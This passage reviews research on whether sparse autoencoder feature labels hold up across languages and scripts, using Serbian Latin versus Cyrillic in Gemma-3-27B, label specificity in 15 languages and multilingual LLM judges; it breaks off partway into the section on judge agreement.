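A label that describes content, such as "rivers flooding towns or farmland", is accurate across input languages if the feature stays active when the same content appears in another language. This is easier to test than the effect of the explanation language because it requires no new labels or scorer. A researcher can keep an existing label, give the model the same sentence in several languages, and check whether the feature is active on each version. Sripad Karne did this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, with Serbian as the main test case. Features whose labels described content were often inactive on Serbian versions of sentences that activated them in English and Russian. They were inactive more often when the Serbian was written in Cyrillic script than in Latin script.

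### The same sentences in two alphabets

Translation changes words, grammar and sometimes shades of meaning. If a feature is active on an English sentence but not on its Russian translation, the translation may have lost whatever the feature responds to. Serbian avoids this problem because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed table converts one into the other. "Airport" is "aerodrom" in Latin letters and "аеродром" in Cyrillic, and Serbian readers pronounce both the same way. A language model, however, receives completely different tokens for the two spellings and has to learn what each means. If a feature responds to only one spelling, a difference in meaning can't be the reason.

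Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a public collection of sentences translated into many languages, about a third each from Wikinews, Wikibooks and Wikivoyage. Each sentence appears in English, Russian and Serbian, with the Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic script. Claude Opus 4.6 also reworded every English sentence and translated the new wording into Russian and Serbian. Native speakers checked these paraphrases and corrected 4 per cent of the English ones, 9 per cent of the Russian and 29 per cent of the Serbian. As a control, Karne paired each sentence with an unrelated one of similar length.

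Karne used Google's Gemma-3-27B and Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind published for the model. The main SAEs have about 16,000 features at each layer. For every sentence, Karne recorded which features were active at the final token, when the model has read the whole sentence.

### How many features carry over

Before looking at any labels, Karne measured how far the sets of active features agreed:

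Jaccard similarity = features active on both versions / features active on at least one of them

When the same content appeared in a different language, script and wording, the similarity averaged 0.39 and peaked at 0.57, while unrelated sentences averaged 0.13. At layer 31, near the middle of the model, a sentence activates about 22 features, so a similarity of 0.39 means that two sentences share about 12 of them, and 0.13 means that they share about 5. A good part of what the model represents therefore carries over between languages. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.1 8B with a different family of SAEs, though the overlaps were lower.

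Some of this overlap might have little to do with content. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that some of the features most consistently shared between languages respond to the punctuation at the end of a sentence, which is close to where Karne took the readings. But unrelated sentences also end in punctuation, so these features should raise the 0.13 as well as the 0.39.

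Changing only the script makes less difference. The two Serbian versions of a sentence had an average similarity of 0.73, or 18 to 19 shared features out of 22. Karne had found something similar in *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), a smaller study of 30 sentences across five Gemma 3 models. Similarity was 0.58 after switching alphabets, slightly higher than the 0.54 after rewording a sentence in the same script. Similarity after switching alphabets rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

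Serbian may be an unusually favourable case, since both of its scripts are in everyday use. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used software to convert Hindi, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters. The overlap between the features for the converted text and those for the native script was usually below 0.3. However, they counted only features tied to a particular language, which should depend on the script more than features for content do.

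High overlap between sets of features also does not guarantee that any particular feature carries over. If 18 of 22 features carry over from one script to the other, an auditor may still be relying on one of the four that do not.

### How often labelled features miss

To test individual labels, Karne used Neuronpedia's labels for features in four layers of Gemma-3-27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had each labelled the features. A third model sorted the labels, and Karne kept only those about content, dropping those about spelling, formatting or a particular language. This removed a third of Sonnet's labels.

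For each remaining feature, Karne collected the sentences that activated it both in the original English and in the Russian paraphrase. Every such combination of a feature and a sentence is one case. The miss rate for another version of the sentence is then

miss rate = cases in which the feature is inactive on that version / all cases

Sonnet labels one feature at layer 40 "Olympic athletes", and Gemini labels it "Olympic athletes and comebacks". The feature is active on an English sentence about Maciej Krezel, a visually impaired Polish skier, and on its Russian paraphrase, so this feature and sentence count as one case. The feature is also active on the Serbian sentence in Latin letters but not in Cyrillic, so the case adds one miss for Serbian Cyrillic and none for Serbian Latin. Layer 40 has 2,143 cases, and the table gives the results for Sonnet's labels at all four layers.

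| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original wording | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, features missed about 480 of the 1,392 Serbian Cyrillic cases and about 100 of the reworded English ones. The average miss rate for the two Serbian scripts was 30.1 per cent, roughly four times the English rate. The miss rate for Cyrillic was 1.35 times the rate for Latin script (95 per cent confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48), or 1.36 times with Gemini's labels. At layer 16, there was no detectable difference between the scripts.

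The script gap appeared in every topic group. When Karne combined the layers and divided the sentences by topic, the ratio ranged from 1.14 to 1.23. This is only a tendency, and individual features can fail in either direction. One labelled "diseases and conditions" was active on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about infectious diseases but not on the Latin version.

A feature that was active on almost everything would have a low miss rate without tracking any content. Karne checked for this with the unrelated sentences, on which the features were inactive 77 to 96 per cent of the time. At layer 53 the figure was about 95 per cent in all four versions, so even with a miss rate of 34.6 per cent in Cyrillic, the features responded to much of the content there, far better than chance but much less reliably than in English.

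### The gap between English and Serbian is an upper bound

Karne tested only features that were active in both English and Russian, which makes Serbian look worse than it is. Suppose a model had three features for floods, one active in English and Russian, another in English and Serbian, and a third in Russian and Serbian. Only the first would enter the test, and it would miss every Serbian sentence and no English or Russian ones. If Karne had required features to be active in English and Serbian instead, Russian would have come out worst.

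The real features are not so neatly divided, but the same bias applies. The cases were selected using results in English and Russian but not Serbian, so in English and Russian a feature has already succeeded and only has to work on new wording. The fourfold difference is therefore an upper bound on how much worse the features do in Serbian. Repeating the test, using a different pair of languages to select the cases each time, would give a fairer estimate.

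The ratio of 1.35 doesn't have this problem, because neither Serbian script was used in the selection. The selection used the English version, in Latin script, and the Russian version, in Cyrillic, so it doesn't obviously favour either script. The gap between the two Serbian scripts is therefore the most reliable result in the study, even though it is much smaller than the gap between English and Serbian.

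### Activity elsewhere in the sentence

The label "Olympic athletes" doesn't specify where in a sentence the feature will be active. The feature could activate on the Cyrillic word for "skier" and become inactive before the final token. Karne would count that as a miss, even though the label would correctly describe the sentence. A detection test would count the feature as active because it covers the whole passage.

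Karne chose the final token after trying the alternatives. Taking each feature's highest activation anywhere in the sentence pushed the overlap close to 1, so it no longer separated related sentences from unrelated ones. That is a good reason to use the final token for comparing sets of features, but a weaker one for testing whether a label holds. Miss rates would probably be lower if activation anywhere in the sentence counted.

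The choice could also affect the comparison between scripts. The average sentence takes 26 tokens in English, 40 in Serbian Latin and 45 in Serbian Cyrillic, so a relevant word tends to be further from the end in Cyrillic. Karne found that the difference in length explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in overlap between the two Serbian versions. This suggests that length matters little, but Karne measured its effect on overlap, not on misses.

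The translation experiments in *Language Defaults Before Content* also used only the final token, and Qian and Scherrer (2026) similarly warn that a signal with no effect there may still be present at other positions.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) also found that features carry over unevenly between languages, in an experiment that counted a feature as active in a text if it was active at any token. Researchers at Alibaba looked for features that respond to toxic text in two of the company's Qwen3 models, using about 5,000 texts, half of them toxic, in each of 13 languages. They ranked features by the share of toxic texts that activated them minus the share of clean texts that did, and classified a new text as toxic if any of the top few features was active. In English, the best classifier scored above 0.90 on F1, which combines precision and recall.

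The researchers then applied the features they had found in English to the other languages. The features worked well in Russian and French, much less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. The larger model did better than the smaller one. The final token therefore can't be the only reason features fail to carry over. But the texts in different languages were not translations of one another, so the Qwen experiment cannot separate the effect of language from differences in what people wrote.

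### Another feature may respond instead

A miss may also mean that the SAE has split a concept across features in an unexpected way. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a spelling feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 that was active on words beginning with S but not on "short", where a feature for that specific word was active instead.

This happens because SAEs are trained to use few features at a time. Whenever "short" appears, the model also represents that the word begins with S. Instead of using two features, the SAE can add the "begins with S" direction to the feature for "short" and leave the general "begins with S" feature off. The reconstructed activation is just as accurate, but the general feature now has an exception that its label doesn't mention. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and found it in every language-model SAE they tested.

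Something similar could happen across languages. If an SAE had a feature for sports reports in Serbian Cyrillic, that feature might absorb part of the "Olympic athletes" direction. The model would still represent the skier as an Olympic athlete, but an auditor watching the general feature would not see this. Karne suggests the reverse, that a more general feature may take over when the model is less sure of the content.

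The miss rate can't show how often either of these happens. According to *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a miss counts as absorption only if another feature is active in place of the missing one. When the researchers compared SAEs on the first-letter task, the rate of absorption had almost no correlation with the plain miss rate (0.15), but a strong correlation with the rate of misses on which another feature for the same letter was active (0.95). Karne would need to record which features, if any, replaced the missing ones in Serbian to tell whether the model had lost the content or represented it elsewhere.

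Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with few active features per token tend to have features with high precision and low recall. Karne's main results come from SAEs of this kind, so the choice of SAE may also raise the miss rate in every language.

### A wrong description or a narrow feature

Even when no other feature activates instead, a miss can mean that the description names the wrong concept, or that it names the right one but the feature detects only some instances. A describer with better evidence could correct a wrong concept. If the feature is narrow, a better description can specify which instances the feature misses, but the auditor will need other features to find them.

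Karne examined 60 misses by hand, 15 from each layer. In 92 per cent of them, the label at least partly fitted the passages that activated the feature most strongly. But the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58 per cent of the missed sentences. In the rest, the feature had been active in English and Russian on a sentence that didn't contain the concept.

Two of Karne's published examples show the difference. A feature labelled "airport" is inactive only on the Cyrillic version of a sentence that ends by saying that Timbuktu has an airport. The concept is present, so the feature is narrower than its label. Another feature, labelled "emergency preparedness", is inactive only on the Serbian Cyrillic version of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners whose demands are unclear. This label was already wrong for the English sentence and is right only for the Cyrillic version.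 The skier example falls between these two, because a visually impaired skier would normally compete in the Paralympics, which "Olympic athletes" may or may not cover.

The hand check suggests that the miss rate may overstate how often features fail to activate on the content in their labels. If the concept was present in 58 per cent of the roughly 480 Cyrillic misses at layer 53, about 280 were genuine. If it was also present in all 910 cases where the feature was active, the miss rate for genuine instances would be 280 / (280 + 910), or about 24 per cent. If it was absent from those cases as often as from the misses, the rate would stay near 35 per cent. Karne checked only the misses, so the true figure could be anywhere in this range. The check was also small, and Karne did it alone, knowing which script the feature had missed.

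Karne takes the close agreement between the results for Sonnet's and Gemini's labels as a sign that the features are at fault rather than either describer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the labels only determine which features stay in the test. After that, the miss rate depends entirely on the activations, so two describers could write equally poor labels and still produce the same ratio.

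A better argument comes from ignoring the labels when selecting features. When Karne kept every feature, whatever its label described, the miss rates at layer 31 were 20.5 per cent for Serbian Latin and 22.9 per cent for Serbian Cyrillic, compared with 20.4 and 22.6 per cent with the filter. The ratios were similar at the other layers. So the features themselves respond differently to the two scripts, and changing the labels would not remove that difference, though a label could disclose it.

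In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) show how to measure narrow coverage without a label. They give GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature and ask it to write ten similar ones, without telling it what the feature is supposed to represent. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

Most of the features Tian and colleagues tested in an SAE for Gemma 2 did well. But of 1,347 features with a very good interpretability score, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. People compared a sample of the passages that failed to activate the feature with the original passages, without knowing which were which. They rated 79 per cent of the failures indistinguishable from the originals, against 83 per cent for passages that did activate the feature, so the quality of the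 new passages doesn't explain the failures. Even in English, then, a feature can have a clear label and a good score yet miss many instances of its concept. Tian and colleagues also found that sensitivity falls, on average, as SAEs get wider.

The same test could be run in Serbian by asking for the new passages in Cyrillic. A low score would show that the feature is narrow, whatever its label. The passages would need careful checking, because Karne's native speakers had to correct many of Claude's Serbian paraphrases.

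### Whether rare forms do worse because they are rare

Karne favours the explanation that features work best on the forms of text the model has seen most often. The table lists each form's average miss rate across the four layers, its estimated share of the web and the number of tokens Gemma needs per word. The web shares come from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The split between the Serbian scripts uses a 2016 estimate that about 70 per cent of Serbian text online is in Latin letters.

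| Version | Share of web pages | Tokens per word | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40–45% | 1.24 | 10.1% |
| Russian | 6–7% | 1.88 | 15.3% |
| Serbian, Latin | 0.14–0.19% | 1.98 | 22.2% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic | 0.06–0.08% | 2.26 | 26.1% |

The explanation predicts this order, but four versions are limited evidence, and the cases were selected using English and Russian, which favors those two. The best evidence is again the difference between the two scripts, but what it shows depends on how common each script is. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne wrote that people use them about equally in everyday life. If that were also true of Gemma's training data, frequency couldn't explain why Cyrillic does worse.

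The languages rank in the same order by tokens per word as by miss rate, so tokenization could partly explain the misses. Tokenization is also connected to rarity, because tokenizers usually give common words a single token and break rare ones into pieces. A model that receives a Serbian word in pieces has to combine them before it can recognise the meaning.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, partly separated these influences by training small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English's share of the training text ranged from 90 per cent down to 20 per cent, the same as each other language. All the models used a tokenizer built from equal amounts of each language.

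Even the models trained on equal amounts of text in each language did better in English. The tokenizer still split many Arabic words into small fragments, which the first few layers reassembled. After further training on Arabic, Chinese or German, the features that changed most were in the late layers, and they became stronger. A language's share of the training data therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least in models of this size. Measuring miss rates on these models would test Karne's account well, since the share of each language changes while the tokenizer stays the same.

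Larger models seem to have lower miss rates. With Gemini's labels throughout, the average Serbian miss rate at the deepest layer tested was 54 per cent for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, 33 per cent for the 12-billion one and 26 per cent for the 27-billion one. The gap between the scripts hardly changed: the miss rate was higher in Cyrillic than in Latin by 9 percentage points in the two smaller models and by 8 in the largest. If this continues, still larger models will have lower Serbian miss rates overall, but the gap between the scripts will remain.

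### Why the gap grows with depth

Between layers 16 and 53 of the 62-layer Gemma-3-27B, the miss rate fell by half for English and rose by more than half for Serbian Cyrillic. Part of this could be because the features became more selective, since a feature that responds to more sentences will miss fewer of them. The features selected using Sonnet's labels were active on about 22 per cent of unrelated sentences at layer 16 and about 5 per cent at layer 53. But a different group, selected using Gemini's labels, was active on 13 to 20 per cent of unrelated sentences at every layer, and its Cyrillic miss rate still rose from 19.8 to 30.3 per cent.

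A more likely reason is that late layers prepare the next token, which must be in a particular language and script. Harrasse and colleagues measured how evenly each feature's activity was spread across their five languages. In the 12-layer models, features in the middle layers were shared most evenly, while those in the early and late layers were more specific to one language. This was true whatever the share of English in the training data, including in a model trained without any.

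Qian and Scherrer traced the order in which three models determine the language and content of a translation. They took sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied its activation at the final token from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. In Gemma-3-4B, copying at layer 16 could switch the output to English, even if the activation came from a different sentence. From layer 17, an activation from the same sentence also improved the content of the translation. The model selected between closely related languages, such as Ukrainian and Russian, only at about layer 24 of 34. The order was the same in a Qwen and a Llama model, with the last step between 70 and 90 per cent of the way through the layers.

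Script shows a similar pattern. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) compared Hindi sentences in the native Devanagari script with the same sentences in Latin letters. Using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a simple classifier could barely distinguish the two scripts in the early layers but was almost always right in the late layers. The researchers also found five attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in the later part of the model that could switch its output from Latin letters to Devanagari.

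If late features combine a concept with the form in which the model is about to express it, a feature for Olympic athletes could easily work better in one script than in the other. This fits the growing gap between scripts from layer 31 onwards, but it fits the earlier layers less well. The gap should be smallest in the middle of the model, where languages share the most, yet Karne found it smallest at layer 16, a quarter of the way through. The looser features at that layer may be masking a difference, or the model may already represent the two scripts similarly by that point.

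SAE features may also capture only part of how models handle language. Qian and Scherrer could not reproduce the early switch to English by changing SAE features, but they could easily reproduce it by copying the full activation.

The depth effect may differ in other models, since Karne tested labels only on Gemma. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* examined Qwen models on reasoning problems and found that the share of features common across languages rose steadily with depth. *Qwen-Scope* also examined Qwen models, but found that toxicity features overlapped most in the middle layers. The best layer for finding cross-language features probably depends on the content as well as the model, so an auditor would have to test for it each time.

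## Whether descriptions of non-English features are less specific

A description is specific to the extent that it picks out the feature's own inputs and excludes others. An accurate description may not be specific. "Word endings" is true of a feature that is active on Turkish verb endings, but it is equally true of features for Italian plurals or English adverbs, so an auditor couldn't use it to tell them apart. The main evidence, from a study of 15 languages, doesn't show that descriptions of non-English features are less specific. One might expect them to be, because the describer may know the other language less well and English may have no short name for what the feature responds to. In the study, the describer did make serious mistakes with non-English features, but mostly by writing something too narrow or naming the wrong language. Its descriptions of English features were the least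 effective at excluding other inputs.

### Measuring specificity

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, proposed four measures of how well a description fits a feature, two of which bear on specificity. For clarity, a language model writes new passages that fit the description. The researchers then compare how strongly the feature responds to these and to random passages of ordinary text:

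clarity = |2P − 1|

Here P is the share of pairs in which the new passage activates the feature more strongly than the random one. Clarity is 0.90 if this happens in 95 per cent of pairs, and 0 if it happens in half of them.

To measure purity, the researchers have a language model judge which passages in a sample of real text contain the described concept, then rank the passages from strongest activation to weakest. At each passage that contains the concept, they calculate the share of passages up to and including that one that contain it. Purity is the average of these shares. If only the first, second and fourth passages contain the concept, purity is (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.92.

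One feature in the paper responds to the idiom "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt", which is close but not specific enough. Purity is high because the passages that strongly activate the feature mention belts of some kind. Clarity is low because a model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing, which doesn't activate the feature.

Feature descriptions often have low clarity. Puri and colleagues tested 1,000 features from one layer of Gemma 2, and Neuronpedia's descriptions averaged 0.43 on clarity and 0.60 on purity. For an SAE with four times as many features, the averages were 0.29 and 0.56. Clarity also depends on the model that writes the descriptions. With the researchers' own prompts, average clarity ranged from 0.39 for the very small Llama 3.2 1B to 0.61 for GPT-4o. A model that is weaker in Bengali than in English might therefore write less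 clear descriptions of Bengali features, though the paper doesn't compare languages.

For the clarity test to tell whether a description singles out one feature in another language, such as Turkish, the random comparison passages would have to be in that language too. They currently come from the Pile, which is mostly English. Given the description "word endings", the model would probably write English sentences, which would not activate a Turkish feature, so clarity would rightly be low. But given "Turkish text", it would write Turkish sentences, which would activate almost any Turkish feature more strongly than random English passages do. Clarity would then be close to 1 even though the description fits every Turkish feature equally well.

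### Scores in 15 languages

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* applied the standard procedure for describing and scoring features to those that respond mainly to one language. The researchers ran Llama 3.2 1B on 1,000 to 3,000 texts in each of 15 languages. They counted a feature as specific to a language if it was active on more than 10 per cent of the tokens and at least 98 per cent of the texts in that language, and less than half as often in any other language. About two million features were tested, and 540 met these criteria.

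GPT-4.1 described each feature from the 40 passages that activated it most strongly. A scorer then used each description to judge 50 active and 50 inactive passages. The median accuracy was about 0.75, as mentioned earlier. Precision averaged 0.85 and recall averaged 0.64, so the typical description excluded most inactive passages but missed about a third of the active ones.

The averages hide large differences between languages. The table gives detection scores for seven of them. Because half of the passages are inactive, the share of inactive passages that the scorer wrongly accepted can be calculated as 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy.

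| Language | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Inactive passages wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 2% |
| French | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 4% |
| Turkish | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 5% |
| Thai | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 23% |
| Korean | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 5% |
| Chinese | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 38% |
| English | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 62% |

English has the lowest accuracy of all 15 languages on both detection and fuzzing, with a fuzzing score of 0.66. On detection, it also has the highest recall and the lowest precision, as we would expect if the descriptions were too broad. The scorer accepted almost two thirds of the passages it should have rejected.

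The likely reason is that GPT-4.1 didn't mention that the features were English. The paper prints two of GPT-4.1's descriptions of English features in full, and neither includes the word "English". One begins "The text contains a wide variety of conversational and narrative fragments", which could apply to a conversation in any language. Puri and colleagues had warned of this bias, suggesting that a language model might describe a feature for a concept in English as representing the concept, but name the language if the feature responded to the concept in another language.

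This explanation must be incomplete. Chinese also has many false alarms, and the two printed English descriptions did better than the English average, with false alarms on 30 and 24 per cent of inactive passages. The study also found fewer language-specific features in English than in most other languages, so the English average depends on few descriptions.

### When naming the language is enough

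The high precision in German or Turkish is weaker evidence of specificity than it looks, because the inactive passages were probably mostly in other languages. The paper doesn't give their languages, but a German feature had to be active on at least 98 per cent of the German texts, which leaves very few inactive German passages to choose from. If the researchers drew from all 15 languages, nearly all the inactive passages must have been in the other 14.

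A scorer could then do well just by recognising German. Given the description "German word stems and inflectional endings", it would accept German passages and reject the rest, and "German text" would work about as well. The part of the description meant to distinguish this feature from other German features would hardly affect the score. Fuzzing probably has the same weakness, since it also used 50 active and 50 inactive examples.

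The features carry a lot of information about the language of the input text. By counting active features for each language, the researchers could identify the language of new texts with an average F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for fastText, a standard tool for the task. A description that names the language is therefore true and useful to an auditor, but it may not be specific to one feature.

A fairer test would score each description on the other features of the same language. Llama 3.2 1B has 13 German features by this definition. If the description of one predicts the activity of the other 12 equally well, it isn't specific, however high its original score. The test would have to measure activity on individual words, since all 13 features are active on almost every German text. It would also be hard to pass, because the researchers found that features for the same language are often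 active on the same words.

### Descriptions that leave out the feature's main language

The paper prints 11 full descriptions of features specific to a language other than English, and none names that language. The researchers picked these features as interesting cases, so the sample isn't typical, but it shows how a description can go wrong. The table contains shortened versions of seven of the descriptions, with their detection scores.

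| Main language | GPT-4.1's description, shortened | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | King Sejong and the invention of the Hangul alphabet | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Thai | the word "Thailand" in various languages | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Hindi | Pakistan, the year 1947 and related political terms | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Thai | polite, formal or explanatory constructions in Japanese and Korean | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
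| Turkish | verb endings in Romance languages | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Japanese | parts of Bulgarian words, especially relative pronouns | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Russian | proper nouns, technical terms and named entities | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The first three descriptions are far too narrow. The Korean feature was active on almost every Korean text in the collection, whatever the subject, but a scorer looking for King Sejong found only 2 of the 50 passages where it was active. The researchers present features like this one as evidence that SAEs capture cultural knowledge. That interpretation fits the strongest activations but describes the feature as a whole poorly, and an auditor looking for features that respond to Korean text would overlook it.

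The error comes from how the examples were chosen. The describer saw only the 40 strongest, and the texts were translations of one another, so the same sentence could appear several times in different languages. A second Korean feature has nearly the same description, and its top passages include a sentence about the invention of Hangul in Korean, Italian, Japanese, Spanish and Thai. The words this feature promotes most in the model's output include "Kim", "Seoul" and "Hyundai", which suggests a much wider Korean theme than a fifteenth-century king.

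The Turkish feature has the same problem. All five passages in its highest range of activation are Italian, so GPT-4.1 described Romance verb endings. In the Turkish passages that the paper prints, the highlighted parts are mostly verb endings too. "Verb endings, especially in Turkish and Romance languages" would have been a better description, and English has the words for it. The omission shows up in recall, since the scorer missed 37 of the 50 active passages, but it might not show up in purity. If the Romance verbs produce the strongest activations, they will rank first, and the weaker Turkish ones below them will hardly lower the purity score.

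It is also doubtful whether this feature should count as Turkish at all. The researchers measure how widely a feature's activity spreads across languages by its entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is each language's share of the feature's activity. The exponential of H gives the number of equally active languages that would produce the same spread. For the Korean feature in the table, H is 0.155, which corresponds to 1.2 languages. For the Turkish one it is 2.096, or about eight. The feature passes the test for being specific to Turkish because no other language reaches half of Turkish's rate, but several may come fairly close to half.

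The Thai feature that GPT-4.1 described through Japanese and Korean has a spread equivalent to six languages. Its two strongest passages are polite Japanese suggestions, such as "why not try a smoothie?", so a description about politeness was reasonable. But the feature was also active on every Thai text from one of the two collections that supplied Thai examples, and the printed ones are casual remarks, such as one about hiring a sailboat. Politeness may have nothing to do with what the feature tracks in Thai. The choice of examples is again at fault, but the feature may also do different things in different languages, in which case no short description would fit. Describing it again from Thai passages alone would help settle this.

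The Russian feature is the clearest case in the paper of a non-English feature with a description that is too broad. Its top passages include Russian names and places written in several languages, and the words it promotes include "Sergey", "Moscow" and "Dmitry". In a German sentence about a Russian chess player, the feature was active on her name in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. "Russian names" would have fitted this evidence, but GPT-4.1 described proper nouns and technical terms in general, so the scorer did no better than chance.

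The Japanese feature shows that a good score doesn't rule out such mistakes. The feature's description covers only Bulgarian, yet its accuracy of 0.73 is close to the median for the whole study. Presumably many of the 50 active passages were Bulgarian, because the researchers sampled evenly across activation levels and Bulgarian produced the strongest activations.

### Style in English, grammar in other languages

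The researchers were struck by two English features in the model's last layer. GPT-4.1 described one as responding to conversation and narrative, and the other to the structure of formal or factual writing. For many features in other languages, it instead described morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words), function words and punctuation. This could mean that the model has finer features for English, or that GPT-4.1 detects style more readily in English.

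However, the descriptions seem more specific than the features, as there is little evidence that the two features distinguish between styles. Each was active on more than 99 per cent of the English texts, so almost every text activated both. The printed passages that activate the "formal" feature include one in which a speaker says "uh" and "um" while trying to remember a name. The features may respond to different words, but the descriptions predicted those words poorly, with fuzzing scores of 0.57 and 0.64.

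The contrast with other languages is also weaker than these two examples suggest. According to the paper's summaries, late features in Turkish relate to administrative, legal and travel contexts, and those in Vietnamese to formal and conversational ones. In Chinese, they include scientific and news language. GPT-4.1 evidently could describe more than word endings in these languages, though the summaries don't show how accurate its descriptions were.

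### Grammar that English has no short name for

Turkish verbs can mark how the speaker knows about a past event, which linguists call evidential marking. *Buldular* and *bulmuşlar* both mean "they found", but *bulmuşlar* implies that the speaker heard about it or worked it out afterwards. English speakers usually leave this out or add a word such as "apparently".

Both verbs occur in one of the passages printed for the Turkish feature, in two sentences about the discovery of a will. The endings of both are highlighted, so this feature is not specific to the evidential form, and "verb endings" is a fair description of what it does there. But if another feature were active on *bulmuşlar* and not on *buldular*, a describer working in English could easily label it "past-tense verb endings". That would be accurate but would also cover past-tense verbs that don't activate the feature. "Reported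 events" would be wrong in a different way, because it would include English news stories.

A specific description has to identify the language, the form and the meaning, for example "the Turkish verb ending -miş, for events the speaker inferred or heard about". English can express this in 13 words, well within the 20-word limit for Neuronpedia's describer, but the describer has to recognise the distinction and give it space in the description. It also has to treat *-miş*, *-mış*, *-muş* and *-müş* as one ending, since the vowel changes to match the verb. The task would be easier in Turkish, because Turkish school grammar has a name for the form, *duyulan geçmiş zaman*, or "heard past tense".

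Pairs of sentences that differ only in the ending would show whether the more specific description is right. If the feature is active on *bulmuşlar* but not on *buldular*, "past-tense verb endings" is too broad. A third version could use the plain ending and add a Turkish word for "apparently". If the feature is active there too, it responds to the meaning and not just the ending.

Even when English has a term for what a feature responds to, the term can be imprecise. GPT-4.1's descriptions of Korean features mention politeness at layer 9 and honorifics at layer 10. Korean marks respect for the person a sentence is about separately from politeness towards the listener, but English speakers use "honorifics" for both. An auditor checking whether a model tracks a user's social status would need to know which of the two the feature responds to.

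### English descriptions of reasoning in other languages

In *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026) also had a language model describe features of non-English text, with a design that avoids one of the problems above. They collected the written reasoning of four models on mathematics problems in ten languages. For each model and language, they trained a separate SAE on numerical representations of the text, not on the models' internal activations. They then gave GPT-4o ten chunks of reasoning that strongly activated a feature and ten random chunks that did not, and asked it to describe the difference.

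Since each SAE covers one language, the contrasting chunks should be in the same language as the active ones. "Chinese text" would not distinguish them, so a description has to identify some other difference. The published descriptions, all in English, are about what the model does. A German feature responds to reasoning that repeats the same phrase or step word for word, and a Telugu feature responds to reasoning that translates the problem into English to clarify ambiguous terms.

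Ki and colleagues reported how often each concept occurs, which gives a rough idea of specificity, but they did not run detection tests on these descriptions. The German repetition appears in 13 per cent of examples. An English concept, "iterative reasoning and re-evaluation of previous steps", appears in 99 per cent, so it excludes almost none of them. One Thai and one Bengali concept each appear in 90 per cent. The published list is a selection and is too small to rank the languages, but it includes broad descriptions for English as well as for other languages.

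Some descriptions lose detail because they quote words only in English. GPT-4o described one Chinese feature as dividing a problem into parts with words "such as 'first', 'second', 'next' and 'finally'", without giving the Chinese words. It described a Spanish feature as frequent use of "Wait" to signal a change of mind. The reasoning model may have written *espera*, or it may have switched to English for that word, as reasoning models sometimes do. Ki and colleagues checked that the reasoning was in the right language, but an automatic language detector could easily miss a single English word. Quoting the original word next to its translation would have shown which one the model used.

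## Whether scorers are equally reliable in every language

A scorer is reliable across languages if it gives the same description and evidence the same grade in every language. Otherwise, differences in detection scores between languages are hard to interpret. For example, the low scores for Chinese features in the 15-language study could partly reflect how well the scorer read Chinese.

Most of the evidence comes from a related field, where researchers use language models as "judges" to grade translations, summaries and chatbot replies. Scoring a feature description is an unusually simple kind of judging, so only some of the findings apply to it.

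### Agreement across 25 languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models as judges on five tasks, including mathematics, translation and summarisation. The datasets covered 25 languages in total, and each had the same items in every language it included. Depending on the task, the judge marked each answer as correct or incorrect, or graded it from 1 to 5. Only the judged text changed language, while the instructions stayed in English. For a feature scorer, this would mean changing the language of the test passages but not of the scoring instructions.

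To measure consistency, Fu and Liu treated each language as a separate rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

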